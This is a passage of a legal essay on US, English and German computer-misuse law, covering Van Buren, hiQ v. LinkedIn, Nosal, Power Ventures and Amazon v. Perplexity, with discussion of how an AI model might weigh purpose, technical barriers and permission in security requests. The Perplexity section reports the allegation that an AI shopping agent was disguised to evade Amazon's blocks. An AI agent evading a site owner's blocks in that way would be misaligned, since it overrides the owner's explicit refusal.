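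The borrowed password makes this a harder case than *Van Buren*. NRA argued that its firewalls and remote-access controls had kept Durenleau out while she was at home, and that Badaczewski had no right to enter Durenleau's files. The firm could cite remarks in earlier decisions, including *Nosal*, that an employee who uses a colleague's login obtains information in an unauthorized manner. The court answered that both women had permission to use NRA's systems, "Badaczewski with Durenleau's credentials". Taken literally, that would mean any colleague who has been given a password has permission to use it, which favors Badaczewski but is hard to reconcile with the idea of authentication.

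The court added in a footnote that even if Badaczewski had exceeded her access, she had not done so *intentionally*, because she believed she was doing what her supervisors wanted. NRA complained that this brought purpose back into a test that excludes it. The complaint is only partly fair, because the statute does require intent, and whether someone knows she is exceeding her access is a different question from why she does it. But the urgent license clearly made the judges more sympathetic, and an employee who had borrowed the same login to steal would have been a harder test of their rule.

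The court first ruled on August 26, 2025. Sidley's *Van Buren in Action* (2025) quotes the requirement of "code-based hacking" from that opinion, and the judges kept the requirement when they issued an amended opinion on October 7. NRA then went to the Supreme Court, where Justice Alito refused on January 28, 2026, to put the ruling on hold (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *NRA Group, LLC, Applicant v. Nicole Durenleau, et al*, 2026). On March 30 the Court declined to hear the case (Mealey's, *High Court Denies Debt Firm’s Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers*, 2026). Declining a case does not decide whether the ruling was right, so footnote 8 remains an open question in the rest of the country.

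### The same problem in England

English judges had faced a case much like Van Buren's more than twenty years earlier. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the United Kingdom's hacking law, access is unauthorized if the person neither controls "access of the kind in question" nor has consent from someone who does. In *DPP v Bignell* (1997), two police officers had operators look up two cars on the Police National Computer for private reasons. The Divisional Court held that the officers had committed no offense under the act because they were entitled to obtain data of that kind, whatever they wanted it for.

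The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected this reasoning in *Ex parte Allison* (1999). An American Express employee in Florida could open any customer's account on the company's system, but she had permission to open only the accounts assigned to her. She opened others and passed the details to a group that included Allison, who used forged cards to take money from cash machines. The United States wanted Allison extradited from England. The lower court had followed *Bignell* and reasoned that the employee had authority over that kind of data. Lord Hobhouse held that permission covers particular data, and that permission to open one account does not extend to another account of the same type.

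*Allison* concerned which accounts an employee was allowed to access, and it does not decide whether a bad purpose alone can make access unauthorized. It does answer the question in footnote 8 of *Van Buren*, which is whether an instruction can limit access without a technical barrier. Only an instruction kept the employee out of the other accounts, and in England that was enough to make her access unauthorized. It probably would not be enough under *Durenleau*, because she was a current employee who broke a workplace rule without hacking anything.

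Lord Hobhouse thought the result in *Bignell* was probably right for a different reason. The officers had asked an operator to use the computer rather than using it themselves, and the operator had stayed within his authority by answering a police request made in the proper form.

### Which reasons apply to an AI company

AI companies' usage rules depend on the user's purpose, but in *Van Buren* the Supreme Court declined to make authorized access under the CFAA depend on it. The companies let a user study an exploit to fix a flaw but forbid the same user to attack someone else's system with it. This is consistent with *Van Buren* because the permissions are different. The CFAA covers the system owner's decision about who may enter the customer portal, not the AI company's decision about what people may use its model for.

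Some of the Court's reasons don't apply to the second decision. The argument about the word "so" concerns one sentence of one statute, and an AI company can write the word "purpose" into its own rules. The fear of prison doesn't apply either, because nobody is imprisoned when a request is declined.

The worry about everyday conduct applies partly to AI models. A model that enforced every purpose limit it came across would refuse to help someone write a personal email on a work laptop. But a company is not bound by a single definition, as a court applying the CFAA is, so it can have its model consider purpose only for high-risk requests, such as a request for a working exploit.

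Arbitrariness is a problem for models too, but it comes from the wording of the request instead of an employer's rule. If a model helps people who mention a security test and refuses those who don't, two testers with the same contract would get different answers when only one of them mentions the test. The company can at least measure this by sending its model the same request in many wordings and checking how often the answer changes.

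Thomas's argument applies better to AI refusal policies than Barrett's does. A company that lets people use its model is much like the car's owner, who may lend the car for one trip and not another. A refusal policy that checked only whether the user had access would be too permissive. Suppose Van Buren had asked an AI assistant connected to the police database to run the plate. He was allowed to use the database, so an assistant following that policy would have run the search, and a real undercover officer could have died. The CFAA can leave such cases to other laws and to employers. The Congressional Research Service mentions trade secret and espionage laws, and notes that Van Buren lost his job. Those remedies come after the harm, but a model can decline the request before any harm is done.

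### What a model can know about purpose

Purpose is much harder for a model to establish than it was for Van Buren's jury. The jurors had investigators' recordings of his dealings with Albo, along with evidence of the money and of his training. None of this was in the database, and his search there looked like any other officer's. An assistant asked to run the plate would have had only a valid login and a plate number. If it had asked him for a reason, he could have falsely said the search was for a traffic stop.

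The *Durenleau* case shows how misleading a fragment of text can be. Badaczewski's email to the Gmail account had no message, only a subject line with a smiley face. At oral argument, NRA's lawyer called it a "winky-face emoji" and treated it as evidence of an intent to deceive. The judges could compare the email with the letter about the license, the text messages between Durenleau and her supervisor, the chief executive's email and sworn testimony. A security model given only the email would have had a record of someone using another person's login to send dozens of passwords to a private account. That looks like theft, so blocking the email would have been reasonable even though the sender was trying to help.

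A person's purpose can also change. Citrin presumably began recording property data on his laptop for his employer's benefit. Someone who honestly wants to learn how an exploit works may later become angry with a former boss and still have the explanation.

The operator in *Bignell* was in nearly the same position as a model. He received a request in the proper form and could not see the private reason behind it. Lord Hobhouse did not think the operator had done anything wrong. But the police could let operators work like this because requests came from identifiable officers whom the force could discipline. An AI company usually knows much less about its users, and the most it can normally do to them is close their accounts. Proper form is therefore weaker evidence of a legitimate purpose when a request goes to a model, and it shouldn't be enough for the most dangerous requests.

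A model can compare the stated purpose with the help requested. Of the three people who want a way into the customer portal, the tester and the former employee want to find weaknesses so that the company can fix them, and the intruder says he does too. If the model's decision depended only on purpose, it would help the former employee, who means well but no longer has permission. Van Buren, by contrast, had permission and meant harm. *Durenleau* would not clearly protect the former employee, because its holding covers current employees, and the court distinguished an earlier case about a contractor who logged on after being fired. So the model's decision needs to depend on permission too, even when the user's stated purpose is credible.

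Suppose the tester also secretly plans to sell what she finds in the customer database, which her scope document covers. Because she is authorized to access the database, the CFAA might not apply to her after *Van Buren*, and the model cannot detect her plan. But to prove that the portal leaks data, she needs only a test account or a handful of records. If she asks for a script that copies every customer's details to her own server, the model can refuse that part and still help her demonstrate the flaw.

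## Permission defined by technical barriers: hiQ v. LinkedIn

hiQ v. LinkedIn, the best-known lawsuit about technical barriers under the CFAA, concerned web pages that had no password prompt. The pages therefore lacked the kind of barrier that looks easier to check than a contract or a motive, because a password prompt either stops a visitor or doesn't.

### Scraping LinkedIn's public profiles

The data company hiQ Labs, founded in 2012, depended on information from LinkedIn, the professional networking site. LinkedIn members choose who can see their profiles, and hiQ used bots (automated programs) to copy what members had made visible to everyone. It turned the data into two products for employers, Keeper, which predicted which employees other companies were likely to recruit away, and Skill Mapper, which summarized the skills of a workforce.

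LinkedIn's user agreement banned scraping, and LinkedIn ran several systems to detect and stop bots. According to *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (Berzon, 2022), the Ninth Circuit's second opinion in the case, these systems blocked about 95 million automated scraping attempts a day, although LinkedIn let in some bots, such as Google's. But LinkedIn also sent employees to hiQ's conferences, where hiQ discussed its business, and one employee won hiQ's "Impact Award" in 2016.

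By 2017 LinkedIn was developing a product much like Skill Mapper. After that year's conference, a LinkedIn marketing director emailed colleagues to ask about the policy on blocking future competitors from scraping. She called herself "a big fan of making my job easier by knocking out the competition." Her email appears in the trial court's later ruling, the Northern District of California's *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022). About a month after the email, on May 23, 2017, LinkedIn sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter, telling it to stop copying data and warning that any further access would violate the CFAA. LinkedIn added that it had put technical measures in place to keep hiQ out.

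Two weeks later hiQ sued, arguing that it would go out of business without the profiles. In August 2017 Judge Edward Chen granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. He ordered LinkedIn to withdraw the letter and remove the barriers between hiQ and the public profiles. LinkedIn appealed, arguing that once hiQ had received the letter, any further scraping was access without authorization.

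### A computer with no gates

The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction in September 2019. The Supreme Court set that decision aside in 2021 and told the Ninth Circuit to think again in light of *Van Buren*. In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit reached the same result. Judge Marsha Berzon's opinion distinguishes three kinds of computer system:

- systems open to the general public, where nobody needs permission
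- systems that require authorization, where the person has it
- systems that require authorization, where the person does not have it, or does not have it for the part they entered

Berzon put public LinkedIn profiles in the open group. She reasoned that *Van Buren*'s gates-up-or-down test applies only to systems that require authorization, because a computer that hosts public pages "has erected no gates to lift or lower in the first place." She wrote that when a site open to everyone turns one visitor away, people would ordinarily call that a ban, not a lack of authorization.

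Berzon found support in the law's history. Members of Congress had compared hacking to breaking and entering, and none of the computers protected by the 1984 version was open to the public. LinkedIn's best reply was that in 1996 Congress added the word "nonpublic" to a neighboring provision on government computers but not to section 1030(a)(2), so section 1030(a)(2) must cover public websites too. Berzon answered that Congress added the word to make clear that people allowed to use an agency's public website could still be convicted for entering its other computers. That explains the addition, but not why Congress left the word out of section 1030(a)(2).

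LinkedIn also warned that companies would have to choose between leaving their servers open to attackers and hiding their pages behind passwords. Berzon noted that the injunction still let LinkedIn defend itself against harmful attacks. She was more worried that companies would create "information monopolies" if they could decide, on any basis, who may collect public data they do not own.

The Ninth Circuit never finally decided whether hiQ had violated the CFAA. Because hiQ stood to lose far more than LinkedIn while the case continued, it only had to show that its position raised "serious questions". Judge Berzon wrote that reading publicly available data is *likely* not access without authorization, and the court sent the case back to Judge Chen.

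### How hiQ lost anyway

hiQ had wound down its operations in 2018, and in August 2022 Chen dissolved the injunction for that reason. In November he ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and by hiring contractors to log in and manually confirm the identities of its customers' employees. When LinkedIn restricted the contractors' real accounts, hiQ told them to create fake ones.

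Chen gave LinkedIn judgment only on the fake accounts. Neuburger (2022) explains in *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn's Terms Prohibiting Scraping* that LinkedIn may have known about the scraping as early as 2014 and did little about it for years beyond its general defenses against bots. A jury could therefore have decided that LinkedIn had given up its right to enforce its ban on scraping against hiQ.

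The companies settled in December, before the case reached a jury. In hiQ Labs and LinkedIn's *Stipulation* (2022), hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn, whether logged in or not. It agreed to delete its scraping code and the profile data. It also conceded that LinkedIn could establish hiQ's civil liability under the CFAA, both for collecting data and for using fake accounts to reach password-protected pages.

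The concession on data collection contradicts what Berzon had written eight months earlier, but it has little legal weight. Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022) points out that the parties agreed on these conclusions without the court finding them, so they set no precedent. Farella Braun + Martel's *What Recent Rulings in 'hiQ v. LinkedIn' and Other Cases Say* argues that the trend toward open access to public data "remains intact". The firm had represented hiQ, but on this point it is probably right. The title of a 2022 guest post on Eric Goldman's blog states the limit of hiQ's victories: *As Everyone Expected Years Ago, hiQ's CFAA Wins Don't Mean It Can Freely Scrape*. Berzon had listed claims that a scraped website might still bring, including breach of contract, copyright infringement and breach of privacy.

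### What counts as a barrier

Berzon's categories work only if people can tell whether a system has a barrier, and LinkedIn's defenses show why that is difficult. In the spring of 2017 they were stopping at least 99% of hiQ's attempts, and hiQ tried to get past them by making its bots behave like human visitors. Berzon counted only a computer's "generally applicable rules regarding access permissions", such as a requirement to log in, although most people would say hiQ was trying to get around a barrier. LinkedIn's defenses restricted how people could collect the profiles, but anyone with a web browser could still read them.

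Prosecutors took a different view of such blocks in the case of Aaron Swartz, an internet activist and research fellow at Harvard. Swartz downloaded millions of academic articles from the database JSTOR over the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's network, and continued after MIT blocked his computer's network addresses. His fellowship gave him legitimate access to JSTOR, as Zhao notes, but prosecutors brought CFAA charges that carried up to 35 years in prison. He killed himself before the trial, so no court decided whether the blocks had made his access unauthorized.

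Even a login may not be much of a barrier if the website gives an account to anyone who asks. For this reason, Bates found in *Sandvig* that the researchers' fake accounts would not bypass any barrier. Yet hiQ conceded that its fake accounts could make it liable under the CFAA. Berzon did not have to address this problem because her opinion concerned only pages that people could read without logging in.

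*United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeal over the Cornell student's worm, raised the problem early. The worm got past a barrier when it guessed passwords, but where it exploited flaws it met no login prompt. The court's "intended function" test covers both methods, which is useful because intruders often exploit flaws without using a password. But someone has to define that function. LinkedIn could say that its public pages are for people to read and not for bots to copy, and hiQ would then be an intruder. Zhao cites *Morris* as an example of a purpose-based limit at one point and of a technical gate at another, and the case fits both.

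In *United States v. Auernheimer*, AT&T's website displayed iPad customers' email addresses at web addresses that AT&T had not advertised or protected with a password. A script collected about 114,000 of the email addresses, and Andrew Auernheimer told the press. Prosecutors compared the site to a house whose front door is closed but unlocked. Auernheimer replied that the information was public. He was convicted by a jury and sentenced to 41 months in prison. The Third Circuit vacated the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place, New Jersey, so it did not decide whether he had accessed the site without authorization. Berzon's categories don't settle that question either, because anyone with a browser could open the pages, but AT&T meant each page for one customer.

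In the German Modern Solution case, a programmer investigating a bug for a customer opened a database belonging to the software company Modern Solution, using a password that was readable in the company's software. According to heise online's *Modern Solution*, he insisted to the end that he had only wanted to find the bug. The company told the police that he worked on a competing product and wanted to harm the company.

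Germany's main hacking offense covers only data with special protection against unauthorized access. In the Modern Solution case, the courts treated the readable password as protection and convicted the defendant. He complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the proceedings had been unfair and that the conviction restricted his freedom to practice his occupation. Three judges unanimously declined to take the complaint on September 15, 2025, without giving reasons, Scherschel reports in *Federal Constitutional Court rejects appeal in Modern Solution case*. The conviction therefore stands. In *Raus aus der Grauzone* ("out of the gray area"), Rudl (2026) covers the German Informatics Society's proposal to reform the law and calls the reform overdue.

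AT&T's web addresses and Modern Solution's password were both weak barriers, but the password showed that the database was closed. If a weak password is enough, the owner's message that access is restricted matters more legally than the strength of the barrier. A technical barrier would then be more like a written notice than the contrast between code-based and contract-based tests suggests.

### Three definitions of a gate

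Orin Kerr has tried to define a gate more exactly. He once favored a code-based test but came to think it too vague. Under his authentication test, which Bates used in *Sandvig*, access is unauthorized if the owner let in only people whose identity the system had checked, and the person got in without being one of them or acting for one. Kerr considers hidden web addresses and blocks on network addresses only "speed bumps", which slow visitors down but leave the space behind them open to the public. Under this test, hiQ's scraping was clearly authorized, and Auernheimer's access probably was too.

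Kerr also holds that social understanding, not technology, determines what counts as authentication. Zhao objects mainly that such understandings change, so people could not be sure in advance what is a crime, and prosecutors could again stretch the law. She also dislikes how much power the test gives owners, who could expose someone to criminal charges by canceling a login.

Patricia Bellia, a law professor at Notre Dame, found five approaches in the courts' decisions and preferred the code-based one. Her test is whether the user breached a code-based barrier to the system or to particular information on it. Justice Barrett quoted Bellia's article in *Van Buren* when she linked authorization to authentication. The digital rights group EFF has argued for years that a hacking crime requires getting through a technological defense. EFF thinks most of *Van Buren* supports that view, though footnote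 8 left the question open.

Bellia's test is unclear about what counts as a "breach". If an employee gives a password to a former colleague, who then logs in, the code has worked as designed, and it is hard to say whether anyone has breached it. A strict code-based test also leaves out permission that an owner gives in words. The software maker Mozilla invites outsiders to look for flaws in its products and promises that it considers research within its rules "authorized" under the CFAA. Those researchers may break through technical barriers, and only Mozilla's promise distinguishes them from intruders.

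Zhao's own proposal combines the two ideas, like the double doors that keep the cold out of a building. A person would violate the CFAA only by failing at both doors:

- At the code door, the question is whether the person got around a passcode or similar barrier with technical tools or by manipulating code. Simply entering through it is not enough.
- At the authentication door, the question is whether the system's owner recognizes the person as someone entitled to enter. Mozilla's researchers would be safe here, because its terms let them in.

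The proposal's main weakness is that it excuses people who use valid passwords they should not have. In one of Zhao's examples, a man paid an employee of the loan company LendingTree for a login so that he could use its paid services. She would find no violation because he manipulated no code, and would leave such cases to contract, state and trade secret law. But the same reasoning would excuse a criminal who tricked an employee into revealing a password, which is a serious gap in a law against hacking. Her proposal might also have cleared the Modern Solution programmer.

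Her treatment of hiQ is also inconsistent. She lists network addresses among the identifiers that can form a code-based barrier, and hiQ worked hard to get around blocks that relied on them. Yet she concludes that hiQ circumvented nothing, because the pages were public. That conclusion requires something like Kerr's distinction between a gate and a speed bump.

### Sorting requests to a model

Despite these disputes, a barrier test has an advantage for an AI model, which can often tell from a request whether it involves getting past a login or reading what is open to everyone. The model can't see a user's purpose, and a contract may be forged. The table applies the test to four requests.

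| Request | Does it involve getting past a barrier? | What the model still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| "Collect the job titles on these public profiles." | No | What the user will do with the list |
| "Make the login on my own server harder to break." | No, it strengthens one | Whether the server is the user's |
| "Help me solve the login exercise on this practice system." | Yes | Whether it really is a practice system |
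| "Help me get into this company's customer portal." | Yes | Whether the company agreed |

The test works best on the request about the user's own server. The user is asking how to keep people out, even though the words "login" and "break" might set off a crude filter. Advice on strengthening a login would hardly help an intruder, even if the server belonged to someone else, so a model can answer without asking for proof of ownership.

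The technical-barrier test also gives a sensible first answer about public pages. EFF similarly argues that, after *Van Buren*, people can port-scan a computer that is open to the public, meaning check what services it offers to the network, without worrying about its conditions of use. Anthropic's policy similarly rates scanning publicly accessible systems as low-risk. A model that refused such requests as hacking would probably be stricter than the CFAA.

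But a request can be harmful even if it involves no barrier. LinkedIn argued that many members would not want their employers to learn that they might be looking for a new job, the kind of thing Keeper tried to predict. Berzon found little evidence that members expected privacy in public profiles, but someone could still collect public details about named people to harass or defraud them. When a user asks for a list of such details, the lack of a login requirement is relevant only to whether collecting them is hacking, and the model still has to consider how the list could harm the people on it.

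The barrier test gives the same answer for the practice system and the company portal, even though permission differs between them. The makers of a practice system build it for students to break into, so everyone has permission. The company may have given permission to one tester or to nobody. A penetration test consists of getting past barriers with permission, so a model that refused every request to get past a login would turn away students and hired testers along with intruders.

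Berzon's categories don't solve this, because they work only if someone already knows who has permission. The customer portal requires authorization, which the hired tester has and the former employee and the intruder don't, but all three see the same login page. A model can use the test to identify what the user wants to do, but not whether the user has a right to do it. That depends on what the company agreed to, which the login page doesn't show.

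A model can check a claim about the practice system a little better, because well-known training systems have names and published instructions that it can compare with the request. If a user describes a classroom exercise but pastes the web address of a real bank, the model has good reason to stop.

A request doesn't always show whether there is a barrier. A user who wants a program to read a list of web pages might mean LinkedIn's public profiles, or pages like AT&T's that the owner never meant to publish. A user might also supply a working password and ask for help searching a database. This looks like routine work to the model, but the Modern Solution programmer was convicted for opening a database with a password that worked.

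A model that works as an agent has more evidence because it encounters the login page directly. It can stop and ask when a task requires a password that the user has not supplied. But if the user supplies one, the model still can't tell whether the system owner gave it to them.

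## Permission passed on or withdrawn: from Power Ventures to Amazon v. Perplexity

Account holders often give other people their passwords without the system owner's knowledge or against its wishes. A bank customer, for example, might give her husband her login so that he can pay a bill, although the bank's rules forbid her to share it. The CFAA does not specify whether her permission or the bank's refusal counts. The Ninth Circuit took up this question in two cases in 2016. The question came up again in 2026, when Amazon tried to keep out an AI assistant that its customers were sending to shop.

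### Permission from the user and from the site

Power Ventures ran Power.com, a website that let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. In December 2008 it offered $100 to the first 100 people who brought 100 new friends to the site. A user who clicked "Yes, I do!" let Power create an event, photo or status on her Facebook profile, and in many cases her friends then got a message about the promotion. More than 60,000 emails promoting Power went out through Facebook's system.

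Facebook learned of the campaign on December 1 and sent Power a cease-and-desist letter the same day. Facebook wanted Power to register with its program for outside developers and accept extra terms, but Power resisted. Facebook then blocked Power's IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the internet, and Power switched to others. Soon after the letter arrived, Power's chief executive, Steven Vachani, wrote in an email that the company should turn the dispute into "a national battle that gets us huge attention."

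In the Ninth Circuit's *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), Judge Susan Graber wrote that Power's access became unauthorized once it received Facebook's cease-and-desist letter. Before then, Power could reasonably have thought that the users' consent was enough, since clicking Power's button was much like letting a friend log in to one's email. After the letter, Power needed permission from both the users, who controlled their data and pages, and Facebook, which stored the data on its servers, but it had only the users' permission.

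Graber compared Power to a man whose friend lends him the key to her safe deposit box. He goes to the bank carrying a shotgun, and the bank throws him out and bans him. He cannot then come back and claim that the key entitles him to walk around the bank. The shotgun makes this an easy case because it gives the bank an obvious reason to ban him. But Graber's rule doesn't require the owner to have a good reason, so Facebook could apparently have sent the same letter just to keep a rival away from its users.

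The rule requires clear notice, so neither breaking a website's terms nor getting around an IP block is enough by itself to make access unauthorized. A blocked person may never notice the block, or may think a roommate who shares the address caused it. Graber (2016), in *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc*, issued the opinion in July and amended it in December to deal with a harder case. A website's terms might revoke permission automatically whenever someone breaks them, which would turn every breach into unauthorized access. She left that problem open, but thought a letter addressed to one company was very different from the small disputes over permission that most people run into online.

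The date of Facebook's letter also affected how much Power owed. The trial court had awarded Facebook more than $3 million in statutory damages under an anti-spam law, plus separate compensatory damages. The Ninth Circuit held that Power had not broken the anti-spam law. Graber vacated both awards and told the trial court to calculate damages only for the period after the letter. LinkedIn later sent hiQ a similar letter, but the Ninth Circuit doubted that a letter could make it unauthorized to access pages that anyone can read without logging in.

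### A borrowed password at Korn/Ferry

A week before Graber's first opinion, the same court decided a second appeal by David Nosal, the former Korn/Ferry executive. His 2012 victory covered downloads that colleagues made with their own logins while they still worked there. The remaining charges concerned searches in 2005, after Korn/Ferry had canceled the logins of Nosal and two colleagues, Becky Christian and Mark Jacobson, who left to work with him.

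Nosal's former assistant had stayed at Korn/Ferry at his request. Three times, Christian or Jacobson used her password, with her consent, to search the firm's database of more than a million executives. The first time, Christian asked for the password because she thought it would be hard to explain to the assistant what she needed. Korn/Ferry still allowed Nosal, now a contractor, to ask its staff for research help on his unfinished assignments, but none of the three searches related to those assignments.

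A jury convicted Nosal, and the trial judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. The Ninth Circuit upheld the CFAA convictions 2–1. Judge McKeown, writing for the majority, read "without authorization" in its ordinary sense of without permission, and held that Korn/Ferry's decision to cancel the logins closed "both the front door and the back door." The assistant had no authority to let former employees back in. McKeown argued that if the assistant's consent were enough, the CFAA would cover no hacking conspiracy that had an insider's help.

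Judge Reinhardt, dissenting, thought the majority had relied on dictionary definitions and missed the real issue, which was "not what authorization is but who is entitled to give it." He thought either the system owner or a legitimate account holder could give it, so access is unauthorized only if neither has agreed. He compared the assistant to a houseguest who invites a man in. Nobody would convict the man of breaking and entering, even if the homeowner objected.

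Reinhardt pointed out that the assistant could lawfully have run the same searches herself while Christian told her what to type. He also described a current employee who asks a retired colleague where a file is. The colleague says it is too complicated to explain and asks for the password. Under the majority's rule, Reinhardt argued, both become federal criminals. McKeown had answered such examples by noting that Nosal's charge required intent to defraud, which family members who share passwords do not have. But Reinhardt replied, as Kozinski had in 2012, that the phrase must have the same meaning in section 1030(a)(2), which does not require fraud.

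McKeown's majority opinion is more persuasive than Reinhardt's dissent about Nosal's case, but less so about other people who share passwords. If any employee could authorize outsiders, a company would have very little protection against an employee who took a bribe. But McKeown did not explain how a husband who logs in to his wife's bank account to pay her bill differs from Christian if the bank has told the couple that only the wife may log in. Kerr's authentication test can distinguish them because it treats someone acting on the account holder's behalf as the account holder. The husband is acting for his wife, while Christian was working for Nosal's new firm. In *Password-sharing case divides Ninth Circuit in Nosal II*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Kerr wrote that the majority reached the right result on the facts but that its analysis was less helpful than it could be.

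### How the Comet assistant shops

The AI startup Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can carry out tasks for the user. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how the assistant works on a shopping site:

1. The user asks the assistant to find or buy something.
2. The browser, which runs on the user's own computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
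3. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back an instruction for the next step on the page.
5. The assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, and the process repeats.

Perplexity's servers therefore direct each step but never contact Amazon's servers. Every request that reaches Amazon comes from the customer's browser.

Amazon told Perplexity both before and after Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* gives Amazon's account that the companies agreed in 2024 to pause AI shopping on its store, and that Perplexity later resumed it with the assistant disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. The dispute centered on the user-agent string, a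 label that a browser sends to identify itself to a website. Perplexity chose not to send one that would reveal the assistant, and Amazon said it needed the label to block the assistant.

Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's store. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, she thought Amazon would probably prove that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. This was the reasoning of *Power Ventures*, though Chesney considered the question close. The Ninth Circuit put her order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

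### Who accessed Amazon's computers

At the oral argument, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the customer might be "giving the key to Perplexity," which then enters Amazon's computers. Stockopedia reports that he also said much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. Under the key analogy, Amazon would have had a good case, because Perplexity would have been in the position of the man at the bank.

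The panel chose a different analogy when it vacated the injunction on August 4, 2026, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. He began with "access", which the Supreme Court had defined in *Van Buren* as entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity's own computers did not enter Amazon's, so Smith asked whether Perplexity had entered through the assistant. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization. "Whoever" covers people and companies, and Smith wrote that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes."

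Perplexity could still be liable if it had used the tool to enter Amazon's servers, so Smith also had to decide who was using it. He concluded that the customer was. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but in his view this alone did not amount to entering Amazon's servers.

Smith supported this reading with the rule of lenity, which counted against Amazon even in a civil suit because the same words define a crime. He worried that if Perplexity's access was unauthorized, prosecutors could charge its customers with helping it gain that access. He doubted that Congress had meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an assistant. The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, and it rejected the claim under California's computer crime law for the same reason as the CFAA claim.

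*Power Ventures* remains good law. Smith distinguished it because most of its analysis concerned authorization, whereas Amazon's case failed at the earlier step of access. The panel therefore never decided whether a customer's permission can override Amazon's refusal. The cases also differed technically, since Power had connected to Facebook from its own IP addresses.

The weakness of this approach is that the result depends on how the traffic travels. If a company ran the same assistant in a browser on its own servers, the customer would give the same order and Amazon would receive much the same clicks, but the company might well lose. Wilson Sonsini therefore advises companies that build such tools to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their tools visit. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't help a site owner who worries about what the assistant does once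 it is logged in.

### What the court left open

Smith wrote that the panel was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The holding covers only access under the CFAA and its California counterpart, on the evidence then before the court. Amazon can still try other claims, including torts such as interference with its property. According to the law blog internetcases, the panel mentioned the dispute over the user-agent string in a footnote but did not resolve it. The blog argues that if Amazon proves Perplexity changed the string to get around its blocks, Perplexity will look less like the maker of a general tool and more like an intruder.

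In another footnote, the panel preserves Amazon's power to regulate access "via private terms of service for its users." In comments printed with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for customers. If they are the ones accessing the site, Amazon might bring its claims against them. Under the court's earlier decisions, breaking the terms would not be enough for a CFAA claim. But Amazon could tell a particular customer in writing to stop using the assistant, and her next visit with it would then somewhat resemble Power's access after December 1. The panel reached its decision partly to protect customers, but it may leave them more exposed to Amazon's claims than Perplexity is.

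Goldman also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce tickets. The facts are unclear, but as he understands them, the brokers ran the software while RMG relayed their requests through many IP addresses to avoid blocks. Smith's reasoning might suggest that Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers. Goldman thinks the cases may be compatible if a supplier that does enough for its users becomes responsible for the access itself, but it is unclear how much a supplier must do.

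### Reactions to the ruling

In August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case with eleven judges. It argued that the panel had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for powerful AI agents that enter their secure systems. A customer may say only "order paper towels," Amazon wrote, and Perplexity's software then chooses Amazon's store, presents the customer's stored login and clicks through the secured pages. On this account, the customer never decided to visit Amazon. *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (Mealey's, 2026) adds that Amazon accused the panel of applying the wrong standard of review.

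The paper towel example undermines the claim that the customer is the one using the tool. Someone who tells the assistant to buy a certain brand on Amazon has chosen the site, but someone who just asks for paper towels has left that choice to Perplexity's software, even though she installed the browser and gave it her login. On September 10 the court rejected Amazon's request to take the case further and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

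Civil-liberties groups had supported Perplexity. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief, ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), out of concern for journalists and researchers who use automated tools on websites. EFF, which filed a brief with Mozilla and others, called the ruling legally and technically right and noted that the panel had praised its explanation of how Comet works. Many businesses also had an interest in the outcome, and the Software & Information Industry Association, the National Retail Federation, a news publishers' group and the main airline association all filed briefs.

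McCarthy, a lawyer who had called Chesney's ruling "shockingly poor", welcomed the new one but noted that it did not overturn *Power Ventures*, which some had hoped it would. Goldman, who is more torn, thinks the law should perhaps respect Amazon's clearly expressed wish, and site owners need to be able to shut out attackers. But he expects owners to claim more control than they need, and ordinary people could face serious liability if they had to confirm their permission before every visit.

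### "It is my account"

A user's claim that "it is my account" is a better reason for an AI model to help with some requests than with others. Suppose she wants a script to download her own messages from a social network. The messages are hers to copy, and if the network objects, it will probably close her account. A model can reasonably help, just as it can help the husband find the bank's payment page. The account still may not be hers, since a jealous former partner could make the same claim, and the model should be more cautious if she asks to get in without the password.

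Now suppose she wants to test whether someone can bypass the network's login page, and says she will try it only on her own account. A flaw in that page affects every other user, and her account gives her no authority over the page. Only the network can permit the test, although it may have done so in a public invitation like Mozilla's. Even Reinhardt's generous rule would not help her much, because he was defending people who use a shared password, and he counted those who force their way in as hackers. A model should therefore treat "it is my account" as evidence about the user's own data, and require the system owner's agreement before helping to attack the system.

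A user may also reveal that the owner has refused permission, for example by pasting in a cease-and-desist letter and asking for a program that switches IP addresses so that her scraper can continue. Power Ventures did this, and it was liable because it continued after receiving such a letter. The model can treat the letter as genuine, since it counts against the user who supplied it. It can decline to help her evade the block and still explain what the letter demands or help her write to the site for permission.

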